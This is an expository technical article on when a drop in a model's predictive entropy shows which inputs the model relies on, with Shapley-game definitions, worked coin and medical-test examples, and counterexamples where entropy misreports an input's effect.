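# Predictive entropy as an attribution signal: when a drop in uncertainty identifies the inputs a model relies on, and when it misleads

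## Entropy, input attribution and two meanings of causal relevance

Many machine learning models output probabilities rather than a single answer. A spam filter may put 97 percent on "spam" and 3 percent on "not spam", and a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes for a given input. Revealing, deleting or editing part of the input usually shifts this distribution, which may concentrate on one outcome or spread over several. Input attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's output. The change in certainty is a natural candidate for this score, because a passage that made the model much more certain presumably mattered.

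Whether that inference is sound depends on how one measures certainty and on what one means by mattering.

### Measuring the spread of a prediction

The standard measure is Shannon entropy. For a predictive distribution p over outcomes y, the predictive entropy is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; 1 bit is 0.693 nats. A 50/50 prediction has 1 bit of entropy, a 90/10 prediction has 0.469 bits, a 99/1 prediction has 0.081 bits, and a prediction that puts all the probability on one outcome has 0 bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain bits as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find a variable's value.

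The calculation takes little compute on a language model. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), a language model labels cases from a dermatology dataset as malignant or non-malignant. The researchers take the probabilities of the two labels, rescale them to sum to one, and compute the entropy. They do this once with supporting evidence in the prompt and once with the same evidence plus a note of how uncertain it is. The rescaling hides any probability the model gave to other words, so 9 percent on one label and 1 percent on the other counts as 90/10.

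Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual alternative to entropy when the outcome is a number. For a yes/no outcome coded as 1 and 0, variance equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50/50 and 0.09 at 90/10, so variance and entropy rank predictions the same way. For other outcomes, they can rank predictions differently. A temperature forecast split evenly between 10 and 12 degrees has 1 bit of entropy, as does one split evenly between 0 and 22 degrees, but the variances are 1 and 121.

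Entropy also ignores which outcome is the likely one. To register that, one needs a divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

If a prediction moves from 50/50 to 90/10, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.531 bits, which equals the drop in entropy. If it moves from 90/10 to 10/90, the entropy is 0.469 bits before and after, but the KL divergence is 2.54 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. For the same reversal, it is 0.531 bits.

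### One value and the average over values

Conditional entropy is the entropy that remains in one quantity once another is known. The term can mean the entropy that remains after one particular value is observed, or the average of that entropy over all values. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) calls the first "local" and the second "global". Two coin examples show how much the two can differ.

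Timme and Lapish describe a pair of linked coins. Each lands heads half the time, but they match 80 percent of the time. Before anyone looks, the first coin has 1 bit of entropy. Whether the second coin shows heads or tails, seeing it changes the odds for the first to 80/20 and lowers the first coin's entropy by 0.278 bits, to 0.722 bits.

*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend who picks at random between a fair coin and one that lands heads 99 percent of the time, then tosses it. An onlooker who doesn't know which coin was picked should give heads a probability of 0.745, so the entropy of the toss is 0.819 bits. If the friend says it is the biased coin, the entropy falls to 0.081 bits. If the friend says it is the fair coin, the entropy rises to 1 bit, so true and relevant information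 has made the onlooker less certain. Averaged over the two announcements, the entropy is 0.540 bits, 0.279 below the starting point.

Mutual information is the entropy before an observation minus the average entropy after it. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two quantities are independent. It is about 0.28 bits in both coin examples, although in one example every observation lowers the entropy equally, and in the other, half of the observations raise it. An attribution for a single prediction concerns one observed value, so the entropy reduction (entropy without the input minus entropy with it) can be negative even though the average cannot.

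### Three families of attribution

Gradient methods start from the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input, that is, from how fast the output would change if the input moved slightly. Integrated Gradients, a widely used version, accumulates the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline x₀, such as an input of all zeros, to the actual input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂xᵢ dα.

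If a model multiplies two inputs with values 2 and 3, the plain gradients are 3 and 2. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 3, and the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, 6.

Perturbation methods change or remove an input and record the effect on the model. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fit 26 published methods into one framework defined by three choices: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to turn the results into a score for each input.

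Uncertainty-based scores track the entropy or variance of the prediction instead of the prediction itself. In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, this changes which model behaviour is measured but leaves the other choices open. An entropy score therefore still needs a removal rule or a gradient, and it inherits the weaknesses of whichever it uses, which are substantial. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

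Much of the disagreement comes from the removal method, the rule for what replaces an input treated as absent. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input. One can fill the gap with a fixed baseline (zeros, or a blurred patch of an image), with values sampled from the data regardless of the other inputs (marginal sampling), or with values sampled to be plausible given the remaining inputs (conditional sampling). Some methods avoid filling by training a separate model for each subset of inputs, and with text one can delete words. Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional sampling agree only when the inputs are independent, which real inputs seldom are.

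In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling can determine whether an input receives credit. They used a US health survey to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed scores for those four inputs and for body mass index, which the model never received. Body mass index scored zero with marginal sampling but received credit with conditional sampling, because it is correlated with inputs that the model does use. Covert and colleagues argue for conditional sampling because no other rule is consistent with the axioms of probability, and they show that it allows removal scores to be interpreted in terms of information. Their argument is good if the aim is to measure information, but poor if the aim is to find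 out what a particular model responds to.

A score also depends on what else is already visible. Suppose two inputs carry the same fact, and either one alone settles a 50/50 question. Removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Revealing them in sequence gives the whole bit to whichever comes first. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is an input's average contribution over all possible orders of revealing the inputs, and it gives each of the two half a bit. Shapley values always sum to the total change. With 40 inputs, however, an exact score for one input requires measuring its effect on more than 500 billion subsets of the others, so in practice researchers estimate the score by sampling.

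A language model's earlier output is part of the input for its next token, so an attribution method must specify whether that output can receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that is translating "The dog is black" into French and has reached the last word, "noir". If the whole text is scored, the credit concentrates on the French words just before "noir". If only the prompt is scored, with the French words held fixed, the credit concentrates on "black". In a test on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the credit and the question 25 percent. Neither set of scores is wrong, but a reader who treats the whole-text scores as a measure of the prompt's influence will misjudge it. Entropy scores need the same care because the entropy of the next token and the entropy of the final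 answer are different quantities.

### Information gain and uncertainty attribution

Researchers compute two quite different things under the heading of explaining uncertainty, and the names do little to keep them apart.

Information-gain attribution credits an input with the reduction in entropy from learning its value. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) apply it to ambiguous questions in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*. In their example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. Their method generates clarifications for each ambiguous phrase, samples answers under every combination, and credits each phrase with the average reduction in entropy from clarifying it.

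Uncertainty attribution divides the entropy or variance of the full model's output among the inputs, as one would divide any other numerical output. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, give the example of a medical system that shows doctors which patterns in a case leave the diagnosis in doubt. Almost any existing attribution method can be used to compute such scores. Schiller and colleagues run a method such as Integrated Gradients on each of several predictions from an ensemble, and take the variance of each input's score across those predictions.

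Watson and colleagues define Shapley versions of both, and the totals show the difference. Write H(Y) for the entropy with no inputs known, H(Y|x) for the entropy given this particular input, and H(Y|X) for the average entropy over all inputs. Information-gain scores sum to H(Y) − H(Y|x). Uncertainty attributions sum to H(Y|x) − H(Y|X), so the comparison is with a typical fully observed case and not with ignorance. The coin examples, with a single input each, give these values in bits:

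| What is observed | H(Y) | H(Y given x) | Information gain | Uncertainty attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked coin, either face | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Friend names the biased coin | 0.819 | 0.081 | 0.738 | −0.460 |
| Friend names the fair coin | 0.819 | 1.000 | −0.181 | 0.460 |

Seeing the linked coin improves the prediction every time, but its uncertainty attribution is zero because the remaining entropy is the same whichever face the coin shows. An analyst who took that zero to mean "irrelevant" would discard the only useful input.

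Uncertainty attribution is still easier to compute than information gain. It requires only the model's predictions on complete inputs, whereas information gain requires the distribution of the outcome given only some of the inputs, which Koenen and colleagues note is intractable in general. Watson and colleagues use uncertainty attribution in all their experiments because they set out to explain entropy rather than information, not because it is easier to compute. Success in such experiments is evidence about where a model's uncertainty comes from, but it is little evidence that a drop in entropy identifies the inputs behind a prediction.

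The source of the uncertainty also matters. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains after more training, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A common way to separate them is to train several models and take the entropy of their averaged prediction as the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the rest, which reflects disagreement between the models, is epistemic. If two models both predict 50/50, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one predicts 90/10 and the other 10/90, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.531 bits of it is epistemic. Statisticians dispute this split, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge, and different fields use the labels differently. Lee and colleagues count the ambiguity of a question as aleatoric, although the person who asked could remove it by clarifying the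 question.

### Reliance and causes of the outcome

Suppose an app forecasts afternoon rain from the number of people carrying umbrellas in the morning. The app relies on the umbrella count if changing that input, with the other inputs held fixed, changes the predictive distribution. Handing out a thousand umbrellas at the station would change the forecast but not the weather, so the app relies on the count even though the count does not cause rain. Humidity does contribute to rain, but the app cannot rely on a humidity reading it does not have. On most mornings the umbrella count will also reduce the entropy of the forecast, but the size of that reduction does not show whether it comes from the app's reliance on the count or from a causal effect of the count on rain.

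*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the distinction precise by defining when an input is irrelevant. An input is functionally irrelevant if some function of the other inputs alone gives the same predictions everywhere. It is causally irrelevant if setting it to different values does not change the distribution of the outcome. The paper also defines statistical irrelevance as zero mutual information with the outcome, either on its own or given the other inputs. A well-calibrated model's average entropy reduction reflects statistical relevance. Concluding that the model relies on the input, or that the input causes the outcome, requires further assumptions about the model and the data.

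Authors use the word "causal" for both relations. Sarpong and Commey define a causal feature effect as the change in the *prediction* after an intervention on an input. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define their feature intervention effect as the change in the *outcome*. They also show that predictive importance can miss such effects. In one of their small simulated systems, one quantity affects the outcome only through a second. When a model receives both as inputs, the first has low predictive importance, although manipulating it would greatly change the outcome.

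The right relation to use depends on the purpose, and Chen and colleagues tested a case of each. They first trained a model to predict loan applicants' default risk, then reset each applicant's inputs to the average, starting with the highest-scoring. Predicted risk fell far more when the marginal scores set the order than when the conditional scores did, as expected when the aim is to explain the model itself. They then took real gene-expression data, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and tried to recover the 40. The conditional scores did better here, at least with a sparse model that picks one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest. However, the simulated response depended only on those genes and random noise, which makes correlation a more reliable guide to causes than it is in most real data.

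A drop in predictive entropy could be evidence for either relation, or for neither. The mathematics and the experiments address three questions: when such a drop identifies an input that the model relies on, under what stronger conditions it identifies a cause of the outcome, and whether it identifies either more reliably than a gradient or a plain removal test.

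## Mathematical results: what an entropy reduction measures

Learning an input's value can raise entropy, as one of the friend's two announcements about the coins did, but it cannot raise entropy on average. This guarantee holds only if "not knowing" the input is represented in a particular way, and several common removal methods do not do this.

### Why entropy falls on average

For a yes/no outcome, entropy is zero when the probability of "yes" is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when it is 0.5. Entropy is a concave function of this probability, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies below the curve.

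Suppose an input takes the value x with probability w(x), and the prediction given x is the distribution pₓ. Someone who does not know x should predict the average, p̄ = Σ w(x) pₓ. Concavity then gives

H(p̄) ≥ Σ w(x) H(pₓ),

so the entropy before learning x is at least as large as the average entropy afterwards. The dome has no flat stretches, so the two sides are equal only if every possible value of x leads to the same prediction. The size of the gap is

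H(p̄) − Σ w(x) H(pₓ) = Σ w(x) D(pₓ‖p̄).

In the proof, each KL divergence on the right is the sum of −H(pₓ) and −Σ pₓ(y) log p̄(y). Averaging the second term over x turns pₓ(y) into p̄(y), which leaves H(p̄). This step requires the "before" distribution to be the average of the "after" distributions, with the same weights.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019) prove in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that every concave measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty, such as entropy, is paired with a measure of how far a belief has moved. Within each pair, the average drop in uncertainty always equals the average movement. Entropy is paired with KL divergence, and variance with the squared change in the mean. The equality doesn't carry over to measures from different pairs, and some measures of distance, such as the ordinary straight-line distance between two sets of probabilities, aren't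 paired with any measure of uncertainty.

An example from Watson and colleagues illustrates the equality. An input X equals 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The outcome Y is 1 with probability 0.75 if X is 1, and with probability 0.5 if X is 0. If X is unknown, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.7, and the entropy of Y is 0.881 bits.

| Value of X | Probability of this value | P(Y = 1) | Entropy | Entropy reduction | KL divergence from the starting prediction |
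|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.070 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.000 | −0.119 | 0.126 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.849 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The two averages agree, but the rows do not. The rarer value changes the prediction most and raises the entropy.

For a single observed value, one has to choose between entropy reduction and KL divergence, because each has a property the other lacks. Entropy reductions add up along a sequence, so the reduction from learning a plus the further reduction from learning b equals the reduction from learning both. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) cites proofs that entropy reduction is the only way of splitting mutual information over single values that has this property, and that KL divergence is the only way that is never negative. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* calls the lack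 of additivity the main drawback of KL divergence, because it causes problems with sequences of observations. Suppose one clue moves a prediction from 50/50 to 90/10 and a second moves it back. The entropy reductions are 0.531 and −0.531 bits, which sum to zero, as they should when the prediction ends where it began. The KL divergences are 0.531 and 0.737 bits, although the divergence between the first prediction and the last is zero.

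Frankel and Kamenica point out that only a measure that is zero everywhere can have all four of these properties: it depends only on the beliefs before and after, it is zero when nothing changes, it is never negative, and it always gives the same total whichever of two pieces of news comes first.

The inequality holds whatever the source of the predictions, so it applies to any model, accurate or not. To test a single input, one holds the others fixed, runs the model for each value of that input, and subtracts the average entropy of the predictions from the entropy of their average. The result is zero exactly when the model gives the same prediction for every value tried, meaning that it does not rely on that input while the others have those values. This is the firmest link between entropy and reliance, and it requires no assumption about calibration. The guarantee does not cover the entropy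 reduction for the one value that actually occurred, so several values must be tried. It also holds only for the chosen setting of the other inputs. If a model outputs the larger of two binary inputs and one of them is fixed at 1, the other has no effect, although it would if the first were 0.

Using entropy reduction to draw conclusions about the data requires further assumptions. Covert and colleagues show that if a model is optimal and the hidden inputs are averaged out with their conditional distribution, the model's averaged prediction is the best possible one for the inputs that remain. Under those assumptions, the average entropy reduction is the mutual information between the input and the outcome, given the other known inputs. This measures the input's statistical relevance, not the model's reliance on it.

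### How a fixed baseline breaks the guarantee

With a fixed baseline, the inequality no longer applies, because the "before" prediction is the model's prediction for one stand-in value rather than an average over values.

In the example of the friend's two coins, changing only the starting point changes the measured effect of the announcement. If the starting point is the averaged prediction, the announcement lowers entropy by 0.279 bits on average, from 0.819 to 0.540. If an analyst instead represents "not told" by the value "biased coin", the starting point is only 0.081 bits, and the announcement appears to raise entropy by 0.460 bits on average. If the analyst uses "fair coin", the starting point is 1 bit, and the announcement appears to lower entropy by 0.460 bits on average, which overstates the reduction.

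With real networks, the stand-in is often unlike anything in the training data. If an image classifier happens to be very confident about a blank image, nearly every real patch will appear to make it less certain, and if it is unsure about the blank image, nearly every patch will appear informative.

Averaging over many baselines repairs this only if one averages the *predictions* first and then takes the entropy. Averaging the entropies of the individual predictions gives a different quantity. In the example above, it averages the two wrong answers, −0.460 and 0.460, and gives zero instead of 0.279.

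### Three Shapley games

Shapley values require a value function, which assigns a number to every subset S of the inputs, treating the inputs in S as known and the rest as unknown. Watson and colleagues compare several such functions, or "games". Here, x is the full input and x_S is the known part of it.

- *Information gain* uses −H(Y|x_S), the negative of the entropy given what is known.
- *KL divergence* uses −D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y|x_S)), which rises towards zero as the prediction from the known inputs approaches the prediction from all of them. Using cross-entropy instead gives identical scores, since the two differ by a constant.
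- *Expected entropy* takes the entropy of the prediction for each way of completing the input, and averages these entropies over the hidden inputs. It is the basis of uncertainty attribution.

A case that Watson and colleagues use in a proof shows how far the games can diverge. Two inputs, X and Z, are independent fair coin flips coded as 0 or 1, and the probability that Y is 1 is 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. Suppose both inputs turn out to be 1. The probability is 0.4 with nothing known, 0.6 given X alone, 0.3 given Z alone and 0.5 given both. Working through both orders of revealing the inputs gives these scores in bits, rounded:

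| Game | Score of X | Score of Z | Sum | What the sum equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | −0.059 | 0.030 | −0.029 | H(Y) − H(Y given x) |
| KL divergence | 0.063 | −0.033 | 0.029 | D(p(Y given x)‖p(Y)) |
| Expected entropy | 0.199 | −0.007 | 0.192 | H(Y given x) − average entropy over all inputs |

The information-gain and KL scores have opposite signs for both inputs. Information gain gives Z a positive score because learning it first moves the prediction from 0.4 to 0.3, which has lower entropy. KL divergence gives Z a negative score for the same step because 0.3 is further than 0.4 from the final prediction of 0.5. A single input can have a negative KL score even though the total can never be negative.

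Switching X from 1 to 0 with Z fixed would change the probability by 40 percentage points, compared with 20 for switching Z with X fixed. But a reader who looks for drops in entropy would name Z as the input that mattered. X has the larger score in absolute size in all three games, so the error comes from treating a rise in entropy as evidence that an input is unimportant.

The expected-entropy game also differs from information gain in how it treats hidden inputs. It averages the entropies of the fully informed predictions, while H(Y|x_S) is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Watson and colleagues prove that H(Y|x_S) exceeds the average entropy by the average KL divergence of the fully informed predictions from the partly informed one. This difference is the information that the hidden inputs still carry about the outcome. In the example above, it is 0.163 bits when no inputs are known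 and zero when all are known.

The difference is largest when the inputs fully determine the outcome. If Y always equals X and X is a fair coin flip, learning X removes 1 bit of entropy, but X scores zero in the expected-entropy game, as the linked coin did. An analyst using a classifier can compute both quantities from the same completed inputs by averaging either before or after taking the entropy. For both, the hard part is drawing plausible values for the hidden inputs.

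The expected-entropy game also has no counterpart to the concavity guarantee. If the hidden values are drawn from their conditional distribution, every partial average of the entropies has the same overall mean, so each input's score averages to exactly zero over the data, however informative the input is. Adding up these scores over a dataset therefore cannot show which inputs carry information, but averaging their absolute values can show which inputs make some cases more uncertain than others.

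### Zero payoffs and conditional independence

A score is more useful if zero means something definite. Watson and colleagues prove a theorem about this for the information-gain, KL and cross-entropy games, and for information gain with its sign reversed. It concerns an input's payoff, meaning the change in the value function when that input joins a particular set of known inputs, and it has three parts:

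1. The payoff is zero for every possible case if and only if the outcome is independent of the input, given the inputs already known.
2. If the input adds nothing in one particular context, its payoff there is zero. When Y is the larger of two binary inputs and one of them is known to be 1, the other input adds nothing, even though it matters in other contexts.
3. The payoff can be zero in a particular context even though the input does change the prediction, but the set of probability distributions for which this happens has measure zero. If one picked the probabilities at random from a continuous range, the chance of hitting such a distribution would be zero.

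The X and Z example above is one of these exceptions. Learning that X is 1 moves the probability of Y from 0.4 to 0.6. The final prediction is 50/50, halfway between the two, so the gain on one outcome cancels the loss on the other and the KL payoff is zero. The information-gain payoff is also zero, because 40/60 and 60/40 have the same entropy.

Near cancellations can hide an input's effect in practice, even though exact cancellations have measure zero. If the coefficient of X in the example is 0.41 instead of 0.4, the cancellation is no longer exact, and the KL payoff becomes 0.003 bits. X still moves the probability by about 20 percentage points, but 0.003 bits is too small to distinguish from zero when estimating entropies from a few hundred cases. Watson and colleagues warn that near violations may be quite common in finite samples because of statistical noise. They compare the problem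 to one in causal inference, where two effects that nearly cancel can hide a real connection.

The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, which no one has in practice. It does not cover the expected-entropy game that Watson and colleagues use in their experiments, and it could not. In the example where Y always equals X, the expected-entropy payoff of X is zero in every case, even though X determines the outcome.

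Shapley averaging weakens the link further, and Watson and colleagues concede that it "muddies the waters somewhat". The theorem is about one payoff, given one set of known inputs, while a Shapley value averages payoffs over all such sets. A positive payoff when an input is added early can therefore cancel a negative one when it is added late. The single payoff, averaged over cases, is the better statistic for whether an input adds anything once particular other inputs are known.

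### An input that sets only the spread

Entropy has one clear advantage over methods that explain a point prediction: it registers inputs that change the reliability of a forecast without changing its centre. Watson and colleagues illustrate this with two independent inputs, X and Z, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome drawn from a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z:

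Y ~ N(X, Z²).

The best point prediction of Y is X. Ordinary Shapley values divide that prediction among the inputs, so they give all the credit to X and none to Z. But someone who also needs a range depends heavily on Z. With X at 0.5, the central 95 percent of outcomes runs from about 0.30 to 0.70 if Z is 0.1, and from about −1.46 to 2.46 if Z is 1.

The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. For a continuous outcome, entropy can be negative and depends on the units, but differences between two such entropies are meaningful. Here the entropy is 2.05 + log₂ Z, which does not depend on X. The expected-entropy game therefore swaps the roles of X and Z in the ordinary scores. X always receives zero, while Z receives −1.88 bits when it is 0.1 and 1.44 bits when it is 1.

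Information gain assigns credit to both inputs, and the credit for each depends on the other. If Z is known to be 0.1, learning X removes about 1.5 bits of entropy, because the outcome must be close to X. If Z is known to be 1, learning X removes only about 0.06 bits, because the noise obscures its effect. Learning Z lowers the entropy on average, but Z's score can be negative in a particular case. If X is already known, learning that Z is 1, its largest possible value, raises the entropy by at least 0.79 bits.

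All three sets of scores correctly describe the same process, but only information gain could identify every input that affects the predictive distribution. Researchers compute it less often than the other two.

### Outputs with several parts

So far the outcome has been a single quantity, but many models predict several at once, such as tomorrow's hourly temperatures or the tokens of an answer. Koenen and colleagues extend the expected-entropy game to these cases. This is difficult because an input can change how the parts of an output depend on each other without changing the uncertainty of any single part.

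They define three games for an output with parts Y₁ to Y_T in a natural order. The marginal game scores each part separately, using H(Y_t). The sequential game uses H(Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1}), the entropy that remains in a part once the earlier parts are known. The joint game uses the entropy of the whole output. As before, all entropies are conditional on the input and averaged over hidden inputs.

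The chain rule of entropy links them. For two parts,

H(Y₁, Y₂) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂ | Y₁),

and the pattern continues for longer outputs. Shapley values preserve sums, so an input's joint score equals the sum of its sequential scores, and the sequential scores show where in the output the effect arises. The order matters for this breakdown but not for the total. In a language model's answer, for example, the sequential terms are the entropies of each token given the earlier tokens, averaged over everything the model might have written up to that point. Adding up the next-token entropies along one written answer gives only a single sample of that total.

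Koenen and colleagues use "cross-component term" for the sum of an input's marginal scores minus its joint score. It measures how far the input shifts the dependence between the parts, relative to a typical case. If the parts are independent given the inputs, the term is zero and the marginal scores add up to the joint score.

The joint entropy of two normally distributed parts with correlation ρ is the sum of their marginal entropies plus ½ log₂(1 − ρ²). An input that raises the correlation from 0 to 0.92 without changing either variance reduces the joint entropy by 1.35 bits, but its attribution in the marginal game is zero.

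Koenen and colleagues built a simulated forecaster to test this blind spot. It had four outputs and four inputs with known roles. The first input set the means, the second set the variances, the third affected both variances and correlations, and the fourth affected only correlations. When neighbouring outputs had a correlation of 0.92, the fourth input scored zero in the marginal game but had the largest negative score in the sequential game. They also cite a proof that any attribution method that keeps the standard Shapley axioms for a list of outputs must treat each output separately. Recovering the fourth input therefore required changing what the game measures, not just estimating the marginal scores better.

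The first input scored zero in all three games. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on variances and correlations, so an input that affects only the means scores zero at every level, however much it moves the forecast. The hierarchy has this limitation because it uses the expected-entropy game. A version based on information gain would credit such an input.

On real data, the extra term can separate two effects that a single score would combine. Koenen and colleagues trained a model to forecast bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. For one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the uncertainty of the whole forecast and strongly increased the dependence between blocks. They also compared two electricity forecasters with almost equal accuracy, DeepAR and the pretrained model Chronos, and found that dependence between time steps made up a much larger share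 of the attributions for Chronos. The size of that share is uncertain because their two ways of estimating entropy from sampled forecasts disagreed substantially on Chronos.

### The parallel for variance

Engineers and statisticians have long asked the same questions about variance. The Sobol' indices, which they use to study computer simulations, divide the variance of a simulation's output among its uncertain inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that it explains alone:

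S_j = Var(E[f(X) | X_j]) / Var(f(X)).

An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that it explains alone, and its total-order index is the share left unexplained when every other input is known. If f multiplies two independent inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither input explains any variance alone, so both first-order indices are 0. Once one input is known, the other determines the output, so both total-order indices are 1. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, explain that for independent inputs the Shapley share of the variance always lies between the two indices. Here it is one half for each input. Shapley shares are never negative because knowing more inputs cannot, on average, leave more variance unexplained. Average information gain is never negative for the same reason.

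The parallel between entropy and variance fails for inputs that affect only the spread. Variance is concave in the distribution, but it is linear across distributions with the same mean. In the example Y ~ N(X, Z²), learning Z reduces the variance of Y by zero on average, because the decreases when Z is small in magnitude cancel the increases when it is large. The average drop in entropy is still positive. A zero in a variance analysis therefore shows only that learning the input does not change the mean of Y.

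For yes/no outcomes, the two measures agree about which inputs have some effect but can rank them differently. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the variance by 0.040 and the entropy by 0.119 bits, while moving one from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the variance by 0.038 and the entropy by 0.206 bits. Frankel and Kamenica trace the difference to the decisions each measure represents. Suppose a person acts only if the probability exceeds some threshold. Variance gives all thresholds equal weight, while entropy gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. Entropy is the better choice if the difference between a 5 percent and a 1 percent risk matters a great deal; otherwise variance is better.

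An input that the function never uses can also receive a share of the variance, just as body mass index received credit in the health-survey model. Owen and Prieur take a function that returns its first input, f(x) = x₁, and add an unused second input that has correlation ρ with the first. If both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, the unused input receives a Shapley share of ρ²/2, which is 40.5 percent of the variance at a correlation of 0.9. This share reflects the information that the second input carries about the first. Owen and Prieur defend equal credit in the extreme case where each input determines the other, because the output is then a function of either one alone. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, list credit for inputs with no effect on the output among the method's limitations, and note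 that it has prompted work on new indices.

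## Mathematical counterexamples: when entropy misreports an input's effect

Learning an input's value is guaranteed to reduce entropy only on average, so the entropy reduction for a single prediction can mislead even when every probability is exact and the analyst has averaged out the missing inputs correctly.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent and then receives one more input. The table lists four possible results, with entropies and divergences in bits. The last column uses min-entropy, −log₂ max p(y), which depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome.

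| New prediction (yes/no) | Entropy reduction | KL divergence of new from old | JSD | Change in probability of "yes" | Min-entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.183 | 0.024 | 0.007 | +0.05 | 0.078 |
| 90/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | −0.531 | 0.737 | 0.147 | −0.40 | −0.848 |
| 10/90 | 0 | 2.536 | 0.531 | −0.80 | 0 |

Ranking four inputs with these effects by entropy reduction would put the one that shifted the prediction slightly, to 95/5, first. The input that reversed the answer would tie with the one that did nothing, and the input that eliminated the model's confidence would come last.

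### A flipped answer

The flip from 90/10 to 10/90 scores zero because entropy does not depend on which outcome is more likely. An exact swap is unlikely in practice, but a near swap is almost as misleading. If the prediction moves from 90/10 to 11/89, entropy rises by only 0.03 bits, while the KL divergence is 2.47 bits.

A medical test can behave this way. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, and 10 percent test positive. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 10 to 90 percent, and a negative result lowers it to 1.1 percent. The test provides an average of 0.343 bits of information, measured by either entropy reduction or KL divergence, but the two measures divide that average differently between the results. Entropy reduction is zero for a positive result and 0.381 bits for a negative one, so negative results account for all of the average. With KL divergence,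 positive results account for 74 percent of it. A doctor who used entropy to explain the diagnosis of a patient who tested positive would conclude that the test played no part, although it is the whole reason for the diagnosis.

Averaging over both results shows that the test matters, because the prediction before the test is the average of the predictions after it. This can stop being true when someone sets an input instead of observing it. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, construct a system of three yes/no quantities in which M influences both X and Y, and X also influences Y. For one choice of its parameter, Y equals 1 in 90 percent of cases if nobody interferes and in 10 percent if someone sets X to 1. The entropy of Y is 0.469 bits before the intervention and after either setting of X. Setting X therefore doesn't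 reduce the entropy of Y on average, even though X is a cause of Y.

A divergence always detects a flip in the prediction. *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation* (2019) calls the KL divergence of an updated belief from the earlier one "Bayesian surprise" and notes that it is zero only if the two match exactly. However, KL divergence doesn't show which outcome the prediction moved toward. A move from 10/90 to 90/10 scores 2.54 bits, the same as the reverse move, so an input that shifts the prediction strongly toward "yes" can receive the same score as one that shifts it equally strongly toward "no". KL divergence is also infinite if the new prediction allows an outcome that the old one ruled out, which is one reason to prefer JSD.

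The change in a chosen answer's probability does have a direction, as long as the analyst uses the same answer before and after. With three or more outcomes, however, it can miss changes among the other answers. If a prediction moves from [0.5, 0.4, 0.1] to [0.5, 0.1, 0.4], the leading answer's probability, the entropy and the min-entropy are all unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.6 bits. Reporting a divergence together with the change in one named answer's probability shows the size of the effect and part of its direction.

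The gradient of entropy can still detect the flip. Suppose that as an input moves from 0 to 1, the log-odds of "yes" fall linearly, taking its probability from 0.9 to 0.1. When the input reaches 1, the probability of "yes" is falling by 0.40 per unit of input and entropy is falling by 1.25 bits per unit. Integrated Gradients applied to entropy, however, gives zero, because its scores add up to the difference between the endpoints, and entropy rises by 0.531 bits in the first half of the move and falls by the same amount in the second. The same method applied to the probability of "yes" gives −0.8.

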